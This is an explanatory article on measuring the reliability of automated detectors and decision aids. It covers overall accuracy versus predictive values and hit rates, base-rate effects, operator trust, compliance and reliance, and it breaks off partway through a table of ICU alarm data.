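# Overall and condition-specific measures of automation reliability

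## Automated alerts, their errors and the operator's choices

Automation reliability is the extent to which an automated system's outputs are correct. Much of the research on it concerns detectors and decision aids, which look for an event, such as a fault or an intruder, and alert a person when the evidence is strong enough. An evaluator can calculate the share of correct outputs overall or within a condition, such as among only the alerts or only the real events. These figures can differ widely for the same machine, and researchers have used "reliability" for more than one of them.

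Aids of this kind are common where a mistake can have serious consequences. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) examines a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes, among other settings, air traffic control, where aids predict when two aircraft will come too close. The system in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) highlights the parts of an undersea scene that probably contain a threat. Such aids work from uncertain evidence and sometimes err, so the operator has to decide how to respond to each output.

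### An operator with two tasks

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared ways of informing operators about a detector's reliability. They simulated a job in which an operator steers a group of drones with a joystick and looks for people in the photographs that the drones send back. The steering and the photographs are on separate displays. The operator can open only one at a time, every switch takes half a second, and the drones drift whenever nobody corrects them. A detector examines each new set of photographs and sounds the word "Danger" if it finds a person, but it is sometimes wrong. The subject is difficult because, as in this simulation, operators must neglect one task to look at the evidence for the other.

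When "Danger" sounds, the operator can follow the aid and report a threat without looking, cross-check the alert, or ignore it and keep steering. Cross-checking means looking at the raw evidence (here, the photographs) before following the aid. When no alert sounds, the operator can assume there is no threat, or open the photographs anyway in case the detector missed someone.

Cross-checking takes time and effort. Otherwise, the operator could do it every time, and the detector's reliability would hardly matter. In the drone task, it takes time away from the joystick. In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), it also required mental effort. Participants tracked a moving target while a gauge ran underneath. To check whether the gauge was in its safe range, they had to combine the readings of a bar and a needle, then compare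 the total with limits that changed every 30 seconds, such as 5500 plus or minus 800.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often accept a flawed aid's output to save attention for other work. This can be sensible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), operators should ideally judge unaided if they tell events from non-events better than the aid does, and follow the aid despite its errors if they do worse. But this comparison considers only accuracy. An operator who would be more accurate than the detector after studying the photographs for a few seconds may still do better to follow it if those seconds would be more useful at the joystick.

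### Why a detector errs in two ways

The terms for a detector's errors come from signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statistics and the study of perception converged (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). An event is either present or absent, and the detector either alerts or stays silent, so every case has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alert when the event is present, and a miss is silence when it is present. A false alarm is an alert when the event is absent, and a correct rejection is silence when it is absent. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event is present. It depends on the surroundings, so improving the detector does not change it.

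Heeger, in a lecture also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the errors through a radiologist who searches a scan for a tumour. The evidence in a scan is stronger on average when a tumour is there, but it varies, and some healthy lungs produce stronger evidence than some diseased ones. The same holds for a machine. The strength of its evidence follows one bell curve for cases without an event and another, further to the right, for cases with one, and the two curves overlap. The detector alerts whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the threshold.

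Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, because some events whose evidence was too weak before now exceed it. It also turns some correct rejections into false alarms, because some non-events produce equally strong evidence. The detector uses only the strength of the evidence, so the designer cannot get the first change without the second. Raising the threshold reverses both.

Which error is preferable depends on the consequences of each. In Heeger's example, some doctors fear leaving a tumour untreated and others fear operating unnecessarily, so two doctors who learn the same thing from a scan may still give different answers. Dixon and colleagues point out that the designer of an automated aid typically makes this choice. The operator then has to work with the resulting mix of errors.

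The threshold has no effect on how much the curves overlap. Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures that: it is the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their spread. At a d' of zero the curves coincide and an alert carries no information. Wixted gives the formula for estimating it from a detector's record:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of events that set off an alert, the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, show why the formula needs both rates. When people watch for rare targets over a long period, the share they detect declines, which may mean that their d' has shrunk or that their threshold has risen. The false alarm rate is needed to tell which, since it rises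 if d' shrinks and falls if the threshold rises.

### Fifty cases and five measures

The counts below describe 50 cases from the less reliable of two detectors that Du and colleagues simulated.

| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms | 24 |
| Silence | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections | 26 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Du and colleagues derived the counts from a base rate of 30%, a d' of 1.5 and a threshold a quarter of a standard deviation below the midpoint between the two curves, a setting that favours false alarms over misses. Because they rounded to whole cases, calculating d' from the table gives a value nearer 1.6. If the threshold were a quarter of a standard deviation above the midpoint, the same theory would predict roughly 10 hits, 5 misses, 6 false alarms and 29 correct rejections. There would be five fewer false alarms but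 three more missed threats, even though the detector's ability to distinguish threats from non-threats would be unchanged. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, critical events in real work are usually much rarer than the 30% base rate used here.

Five measures follow from the original table.

| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success likelihood | Correct outputs among all outputs | (13 + 24) / 50 | 74% |
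| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Real threats among the alerts | 13 / 24 | 54% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Threat-free cases among the silences | 24 / 26 | 92% |
| Hit rate | Alerts among the real threats | 13 / 15 | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate | Silences among the threat-free cases | 24 / 35 | 69% |

Overall success likelihood, also called overall accuracy or overall reliability, uses all 50 cases and counts hits and correct rejections equally. The other four measures are condition-specific, meaning that each uses only some of the cases.

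The predictive values start from what the detector did. PPV is the probability that the event is present given an alert, which mathematicians write P(event | alert), reading the upright bar as "given". It ignores the 26 silent cases altogether. NPV is P(no event | silence), and the 24 alerts have no bearing on it. The hit rate and the correct rejection rate start from how things really stood. The hit rate, P(alert | event), concerns only the 15 cases with a threat, and the correct rejection rate, P(silence | no event), only the 35 without. (The number 24 appears twice in the table by coincidence, once for alerts and once for correct rejections.)

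PPV and the hit rate are easy to confuse because both have the same 13 hits as their numerator. The hit rate is the share of the 15 threats that were detected (87%), while PPV is the share of the 24 alerts that were correct (54%). Converting one into the other requires Bayes' theorem and the base rate.

Researchers use "reliability" to mean different measures. In the earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review, for example, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) reported an aid's reliability as its total number of errors, while Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used the word for what was essentially the hit rate.

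### Trust, compliance and reliance

An operator's attitude toward an aid is separate from how the operator uses it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

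Trust influences operators' behaviour but does not determine it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite users who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but used a poor system because they had too much to do. A trust rating is therefore weak evidence of how an operator will act, and researchers also measure the actions directly.

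Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested measuring two kinds of action, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as an alert directs, and reliance is taking no precaution when the aid is silent. Together they are called dependence. Neither term implies that the operator acted correctly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), for example, uses compliance for the response to an alarm "whether true or false". An operator who relies too heavily stops monitoring during long silences, and one who complies too readily accepts every alert without confirming it.

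Cross-checking complicates the measurement. If an operator hears "Danger", opens the photographs, sees a person and reports a threat, the report agrees with the alert but is based on what the operator saw. Du and colleagues do not count this as compliance. They define compliance as the probability that the operator reports a threat without cross-checking when there is an alert, and reliance as the probability that the operator neither reports nor cross-checks when the aid is silent. Dixon and colleagues used broader signs. They treated a slow response to an alert as reduced compliance, and poor tracking while the aid was silent as reduced reliance, reasoning that the operator must have been watching the gauge. Compliance figures from the two laboratories are therefore not directly comparable.

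In research on advice from AI systems, "reliance" usually means accepting the advice, whatever it is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds the case of delegating a task that one should have kept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) and Lee and See also use the word broadly. Applied to a detector, the broad sense would cover both an operator who believes a false alarm and one who accepts the detector's silence when it should have alerted. Work on alarms still uses the narrow sense; *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes reliance as compliance with non-alerts.

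"Sensitivity" is more confusing, because both of its meanings concern detection. In medicine it means the hit rate, but in signal detection theory it means d', which is how Skinner and Giesbrecht use it. Lowering a detector's threshold can raise its hit rate without changing d', so a claim of improved sensitivity may not describe a better detector. Medicine's companion term, "specificity", means the correct rejection rate, but Lee and See use it for how narrowly a person's trust attaches to one part or function of a system.

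Calibrating trust to what a system can do is a clear enough aim if one quantity expresses that ability. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave groups of pilots flying simulated drones aids that were 60% reliable. One aid had a low threshold and produced false alerts, and the other had a high threshold and produced misses. A pilot who knew only the 60% would not have known whether to doubt the alerts or the silence. For the detector in the 50-case table, a manufacturer could truthfully quote 74%, 54%, 92%, 87% or 69%. Which of these does an operator need in order to decide when to follow the aid and when to look?

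## What the overall success rate measures and conceals

*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) states that people generally describe an automated system's performance by how often it is correct. For the detector in the 50-case table, that figure is 74%, which averages a PPV of 54% for alerts and an NPV of 92% for silences. The operator responds to either an alert or a silence at any moment, so 74% is never the probability that the current output is correct.

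### Two weighted averages

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive two formulas for the overall figure. One starts from how things really stood:

overall success likelihood = hit rate × base rate + correct rejection rate × (1 − base rate)

For the 50 cases, this gives 0.30 × 87% + 0.70 × 69% = 74%. The other formula starts from what the detector did:

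overall success likelihood = PPV × share of alerts + NPV × share of silences

The detector alerted in 24 of the 50 cases (48%), so the overall success rate is 0.48 × 54% + 0.52 × 92% = 74%. The two formulas agree because they add up the same correct outputs. The hit rate times the base rate is 13/15 × 15/50, and PPV times the share of alerts is 13/24 × 24/50. Both equal 13/50, the hits as a share of all cases. The other term in each formula is 24/50, the share of correct rejections.

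If a detector sometimes alerts and sometimes stays silent, its overall success rate is a weighted average of PPV and NPV, so it lies between them unless they are equal. An operator who applied the 74% overall rate to every output would overestimate the reliability of alerts by 20 percentage points and underestimate the reliability of silences by 18.

The overall success rate is closer to the predictive value of the more common output, which for most alarms is silence. Suppose a detector alerts in 5% of cases, with an NPV of 99% and a PPV of 30%. Its overall success rate is about 96%. If its PPV fell to 10%, so that nine in ten alerts were false, the overall rate would fall by only one percentage point.

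A low overall figure can be just as misleading. Grunau and Linn consider a blood test for prostate cancer with a hit rate of 21% and a correct rejection rate of 91%. Autopsies suggest that about 80% of men in their 70s have the disease. At that base rate, the test is correct only 35% of the time overall, but a positive result is correct 90% of the time. Nearly all the test's errors are false negatives.

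For men in their 50s, with a base rate of about 40%, the same calculation gives 63%. The test has the same hit rate and correct rejection rate in both age groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rate. Researchers often choose the mix of cases in an evaluation, and that choice can affect the overall success rate. In one study that Grunau and Linn use, 65% of the patients had heart disease, and an exercise test was 71% correct. If only 5% had had the disease, the test would have been about 89% correct.

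The base rate can change which of two aids has the higher overall success rate. Zuniga and colleagues built four aids with the same d' but different thresholds. One had a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 15%, and another had rates of 67% and 3%. If half of all cases contained an event, the first aid would be correct 88% of the time and the second 82%. If a tenth of cases contained one, the first would be correct 86% of the time and the second 94%.

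### Two detectors that are both 90% correct

Suppose two detectors examine the same 100 cases, 20 of which contain an event. Each makes ten errors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 11 |
| Misses | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms | 8 | 1 |
| Correct rejections | 72 | 79 |
| Overall success likelihood | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 69% | 92% |
| NPV | 97% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 55% |

Almost a third of A's alerts are false, compared with one in twelve of B's. But an event is present in about 10% of B's silences, nearly four times the share for A. Operators therefore have more reason to check A's alerts and B's silences. The detectors are about equally good at distinguishing events from non-events (d' is about 2.6 for A and 2.4 for B), so they differ mainly in their thresholds.

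For detector B, 90% happens to describe both alerts and silences fairly well, but it doesn't show that B misses nearly half of all events. The nine misses barely reduce NPV because B's silences also include 79 correct rejections.

The overall figure also counts every error equally. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, A's ten errors do as much harm as 28 false alarms, and B's do as much as 91.

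Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, compared two aids that were each correct in 60 of 80 cases. The first had 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and the second had 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The first therefore had a PPV of 78% and an NPV of 71%, while the second had a PPV of 72% and an NPV of 82%. In two experiments, student pilots did a tracking task while an aid warned them of aircraft on a collision course. Although the differences between the aids were fairly small, the pilots complied less with the one that gave more false alarms.

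### A detector that never alerts

When events are rare, a detector can be correct nearly all the time without ever alerting. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain an event, a base rate of 1%. A detector that never alerts is correct in the other 990 cases, or 99%. A working detector that finds 9 of the 10 events and raises 49 false alarms is correct in only 95% of cases.

Nevertheless, only the working detector is useful. An alert from it raises the probability of an event from 1% to 16%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.1%. The detector that never alerts leaves the probability at 1%.

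Switching off any detector's alerts turns its hits into misses and its false alarms into correct rejections. The overall success rate therefore rises whenever false alarms outnumber hits, that is, whenever PPV is below 50%. Many real systems have a PPV that low. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alerts may be false.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how meteorologists encountered this problem in 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in particular districts.

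| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's forecasts were 96.6% correct. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Finley's forecasts still contained information, because a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others.

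Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct rejections and dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. This gives Finley 28/123, or 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 52%. Both measures solve the immediate problem by giving zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, but Finley's scores on them are very different. In 1893 the meteorologist Köppen concluded that finding one faultless number for a forecast's worth was "almost as impossible as to estimate the value of a person". He preferred to tabulate what weather had followed each kind of forecast. For Finley's forecasts, such a table contains PPV and NPV.

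Finley had a definite number of cases to count, but someone evaluating a detector that runs continuously has to decide what counts as a correct rejection. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined software that predicts when two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The engineers who tested it had counted every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. On that count, the best version of the software was 96% correct, but it was 19% correct when the correct rejections were left out, as in Gilbert's measure.

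Many of those correct rejections were uninformative, because a controller would hardly worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart. An evaluator could raise the overall figure further just by including pairs that were even further apart. This choice does not affect PPV, which uses only the alerts. PPV was about 20%, or four false alerts for each true one, so the software would have had a higher overall figure if it had never alerted. The overall figure also made the engineers' progress look small, because their changes raised it only from 92% to 96% while nearly doubling PPV from about 10%.

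### How reliable an aid must be to help

There are still good reasons to calculate the overall success rate. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, which concerns antibody tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, argues that it should take priority over the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Its reasons are that patients most need a correct result and that neither of those rates accounts for how common the condition is. The argument is sound when the calculation uses the real base rate and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, because the detector with the highest overall success rate then also does the least harm.

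The overall figure also has some success in predicting whether people perform better with an aid than without one. The best-known evidence is Wickens and Dixon's *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), which Rein and colleagues describe in detail. By their count, it drew on 16 studies. In each one, people could see all the raw evidence for themselves and knew that the aid was imperfect. The studies yielded 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (A few comparisons, from studies with several levels of reliability, scored 2 or −2.)

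They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's overall reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%, so an aid with reliability below about 70% was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

An aid could do harm even when people can see the evidence and are free to ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold at around 75%, explain that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better without it.

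Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter method. They measured the size of each effect in standard deviations instead of scoring whether it was statistically significant. Significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a trivial effect in a large study could score 1 and a substantial effect in a small study could score 0. They also dropped studies without a suitable unaided condition and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. More reliable aids again helped more, and each extra 10 percentage points of reliability went with a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The break-even point was 65%, close to the original estimate, but its confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

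In the same analysis, neither PPV nor the hit rate reliably predicted how much an aid helped. The false alarm rate seemed to, but the relationship changed direction when Rein and colleagues removed four influential results. These findings count in favour of the overall success rate, but they are weak evidence that the other measures do not matter, because 12 studies of very different tasks could easily fail to reveal an effect.

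A break-even point of 65% or 70% also shouldn't be treated as a fixed standard. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no break-even point to estimate. The effects also varied widely among aids with the same overall success rate. In one of the two studies, aids that were 60% reliable had effects ranging from −2.4 to +0.4 standard deviations, depending on the kind of error the aid made and how the researchers measured performance.

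The underlying studies calculated reliability in different ways. Some reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of the cases. The air traffic software would easily pass a 65% standard if correct rejections were counted as successes, but would fall far short if they were excluded. If they were counted, a detector that never alerts would also pass at any base rate below 35%.

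The break-even point probably also depends on the operator. Most participants were not experts in the task, and Rein and colleagues suggest that experienced controllers, who already perform well unaided, might do worse with an aid, even one that is 80% or 90% reliable.

In a later experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to distinguish events from non-events, but the 60% aid did not. This fits the general pattern and is consistent with a break-even point between 60% and 85%, but it does not locate that point more precisely.

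### Overall reliability and trust

Overall reliability also predicts how much people come to trust an aid. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested 75 people's memory of a series of pictures in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the group. The researchers told participants that the aid was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

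| Aid's reliability | Average trust after 40 trials | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 26 |
| 80% | 74 | 17 |
| 90% | 82 | 15 |

Reliability clearly affected the averages, but people within each group differed a great deal, especially with the 70% aid. Some of this variation came from participants' existing attitudes, since those who were more inclined to trust machines before the experiment also trusted the aid more at the end.

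The overall success rate did not predict how much trust changed from one trial to the next. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1 or 2 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 4 or 5, with no significant difference between the three groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that the less reliable aids ended with lower trust because they made more errors, each of which reduced trust by about the same amount. The drop in trust after an error also depended on the participant's final answer. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one.

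The overall figure suits this task unusually well. The aid always recommended either the left or the right picture, and a wrong recommendation meant much the same thing whichever side it named. Unlike a detector, the aid had no separate alerts and silences for people to trust differently. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn an aid's overall reliability from experience, but not whether they would apply that same level of trust to a detector's alerts and its silences.

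### One operator and one alert

The overall success rate predicts how often an operator who always follows the detector will be right. With the 50-case detector, an operator who reported a threat at each alert and no threat at each silence would be right in 74% of cases. A manager deciding whether to let the detector run without supervision might reasonably start from that number. The break-even studies similarly examine whether a group of people will perform better on average with an aid.

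If the drone operator followed every "Danger" alert without looking, they would be wrong almost half the time, because the alerts have a PPV of 54%. The detector's good record when silent doesn't help the operator judge an alert. The 54% is also an average over clear and blurred photographs, and the operator may be able to tell which kind the detector has just examined.

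## Predictive values and hit rates

When "Danger" sounds, the drone operator knows that the detector has alerted but not whether there is a threat. The operator therefore needs PPV. The hit rate applies only when there is a threat, and an operator who already knew there was one would not need the detector. NPV and the correct rejection rate differ in the same way. Du and colleagues describe predictive values as more direct because an operator can act on them without further calculation, but has to combine hit and correct rejection rates with the base rate before drawing any conclusion about the current output.

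Operators are nonetheless more likely to receive hit rates and correct rejection rates, the less direct figures, because an engineer can measure them on a set of test cases without knowing how common events will be in service. Du and colleagues give the example of an HIV test advertised as 99% accurate, meaning that 99% of infected people test positive and 99% of healthy people test negative. A patient who tests positive still does not know how likely they are to be infected.

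### Bayes' theorem and the baggage example

Bayes' theorem converts one kind of figure into the other. As a share of all cases, hits equal the hit rate times the base rate. False alarms equal the false alarm rate (1 minus the correct rejection rate) times the share of cases without an event. Every alert is one or the other, so:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

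Silences consist of correct rejections and misses. With the miss rate equal to 1 minus the hit rate:

NPV = (correct rejection rate × (1 − base rate)) / (correct rejection rate × (1 − base rate) + miss rate × base rate)

Du and colleagues apply the theorem to an imaginary airport security officer whose detector has a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95% each. One bag in a hundred contains a threat.

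PPV = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

NPV = (0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 99.95%

The low PPV is easier to understand from the expected counts for 10,000 bags.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags only 5% of harmless bags, but there are 99 times as many harmless bags as dangerous ones, so its false alarms outnumber its hits by about five to one.

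The theorem is shorter in terms of odds. The odds of an event after an alert are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. The detector's likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so an alert changes the odds of a threat from 1 to 99 into 19 to 99. Most alerts are therefore true only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against an event, so at a base rate of 1% the ratio would have to exceed 99.

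### Two mistakes about hit rates

Many people would expect the officer's alert to be right 95% of the time. They could reach that answer through the inverse fallacy, which is reading the hit rate as if it were the PPV, or through base-rate neglect, which is giving too little or no weight to how rare the event is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes the two mistakes as intertwined.

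Both mistakes produce 95% here only because the detector's hit rate and correct rejection rate are equal. They give different answers for the 50-case detector, whose PPV is 54%. Someone who read its hit rate as its PPV would expect 87% of its alerts to be true. Someone who ignored the base rate, in effect treating threats and non-threats as equally common, would expect 73%.

Hefter and colleagues gave eight medical problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Each problem stated the base rate, hit rate and correct rejection rate as percentages, and participants had to say how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence.

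That measure ran from −4 (always wrong and very certain) to +4 (always right and very certain). The average was −0.73, which Hefter and colleagues consider consistent with misconceptions. But a score so close to zero suggests that many participants were unsure of their wrong answers. On the open-ended problems, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculated value, apart from rounding, so the error rates do not show how far off people were.

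Stating the same information as counts makes the problem easier. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) illustrates this with a problem about heroin addiction. In percentages, 0.01% of a population is addicted, and fresh needle marks are found on 100% of addicts and 0.19% of everyone else. In counts, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. The probability that a person with needle marks is addicted is therefore 10/200, or 5%.

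Counts like these, called natural frequencies, reduce base-rate neglect because they already include the base rate. The 190 is larger than the 10 because non-addicts are so much more common, and the reader does not have to make a separate adjustment. But the counts must keep the real proportions between the groups. Saying that the baggage detector alerts for "5 of every 100 harmless bags" omits the base rate just as "5%" does.

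A meta-analysis cited by Weber and colleagues found that 4% of people solve such problems when given percentages and 24% when given natural frequencies. Results vary by group. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports a rise from 7% to 45% among medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a rise from 20% to 39%. Natural frequencies also worked better than odds and likelihood ratios, even though the odds calculation is short. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with 329 students, 36% found the PPV from natural frequencies and 22% from odds.

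Most people in nearly all of these groups still failed. Weber and colleagues found that many participants who received counts converted them back into percentages and then attempted the harder calculation. They suggest that schools are partly responsible, because pupils learn to treat probabilities as the proper way to solve such problems. Designers could avoid this difficulty by giving operators the predictive values directly. In Du and colleagues' own experiment, the operators who received hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores.

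### Predictive values depend on the base rate

A predictive value holds only at the base rate for which it was calculated. The 50-case detector's predictive values would change, for example, if it were used where threats are rarer but just as easy to detect.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Overall success likelihood | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 69% | 74% | 54% | 92% |
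| 10% | 87% | 69% | 70% | 23% | 98% |
| 1% | 87% | 69% | 69% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

At a base rate of 1%, an operator who still believed the original PPV would expect half of the alerts to be true, but only about one in 37 would be. The lower base rate also raises NPV, which makes the absence of an alert more trustworthy.

The overall figure gives almost no warning of this. Grunau and Linn rearrange its formula to show why:

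overall success likelihood = correct rejection rate + (hit rate − correct rejection rate) × base rate

The base rate affects overall success only to the extent that the hit rate and correct rejection rate differ. For this detector they differ by 18 percentage points, so lowering the base rate by 29 points reduces overall success by about 5 points. For the baggage detector the two rates are equal, so it is 95% correct at every base rate. Yet its PPV is 89% when 30% of bags contain threats and 16% when 1% do.

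A better detector or a higher threshold would raise PPV, but perhaps not enough. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV. According to signal detection theory, for half of its alerts to be true at a base rate of 1%, a detector with a d' of 1.5 would need a threshold so high that it missed about 98% of events. A detector with a d' of 3 would miss about 29%.

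Laboratory experiments can therefore make alerts seem more trustworthy than they would be in real use. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint at which 30% of bags contained a forbidden item. The best of the simulated aids was 90% reliable overall and gave 34 alerts per 100 bags, of which 27 were true, so its PPV was 79%. With the same hit and correct rejection rates but a base rate of 1%, its PPV would be 8%. Participants who learned to trust that aid's alerts in the laboratory would be wrong to trust them as much at a real checkpoint, where forbidden items are much rarer.

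The base rate can also change quickly for a detector that stays in one place. Hefter and colleagues describe calculations by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, for a rapid COVID-19 test with a hit rate of 80% and a correct rejection rate of 98%. If 5 in 10,000 people were infected, 2% of positive results would be correct. If 1,000 in 10,000 were infected, 82% would be correct, so a single PPV printed on the package could not stay accurate throughout an epidemic.

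### When hit rates change too

The calculations above assume that only the number of events changes, not their kind. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this assumption often fails in medicine. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test is most likely to misclassify people near the boundary. Diabetes, for example, may be defined as a fasting blood glucose of at least 7 mmol/L. A small measurement error rarely changes the diagnosis for someone whose true level is 12, but it can easily do so for someone at 7.1.

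If glucose levels are lower throughout a population, fewer people have diabetes, and a larger share of those who do are only just above the boundary, so the hit rate falls. The correct rejection rate rises because a larger share of healthy people are well below the boundary. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this and found that both rates varied by about 30% as the base rate changed.

However, the base rate itself is not the cause. In two of their simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. The test had a hit rate of 85% and a correct rejection rate of 95% in one population, but those rates were 98% and 99% in the other, which had fewer borderline cases.

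Bayes' theorem cannot correct for such a difference. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who finds two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and gave a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 97% each. The other tested the general population and gave a hit rate of 72% and a correct rejection rate of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection. Using that base rate, the doctor would calculate a PPV of 78% from the hospital report and 50% from the other.

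The direction in which the rates will change is hard to predict. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 156 studies of 13 tests, comparing patients before and after referral to a specialist. All seven of the symptoms and signs studied had a higher hit rate before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points, although the hit rate is usually expected to be higher after referral because referred patients tend to have more pronounced disease. The hit rate for sinus ultrasound, in contrast, was 22 points lower before referral. Many of these estimates were imprecise, and the confidence intervals overlapped for six of the seven symptoms and signs.

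The same problem can affect a machine's correct rejection rate, as it did when engineers tested the air traffic software on many pairs of aircraft that were easy to dismiss. A hit rate or correct rejection rate therefore carries over from one place to another better than a predictive value does, but only if the cases in both places are similarly difficult.

### How often real alarms are true

The most detailed field measurements come from intensive care, where monitors sound an alarm if a patient's heartbeat or another vital sign appears abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and audible ones sounded 187 times per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then examined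 the recorded signals for 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds and classified all but 15.

| Alarm | True | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm) | 107 | 51 | 68% |
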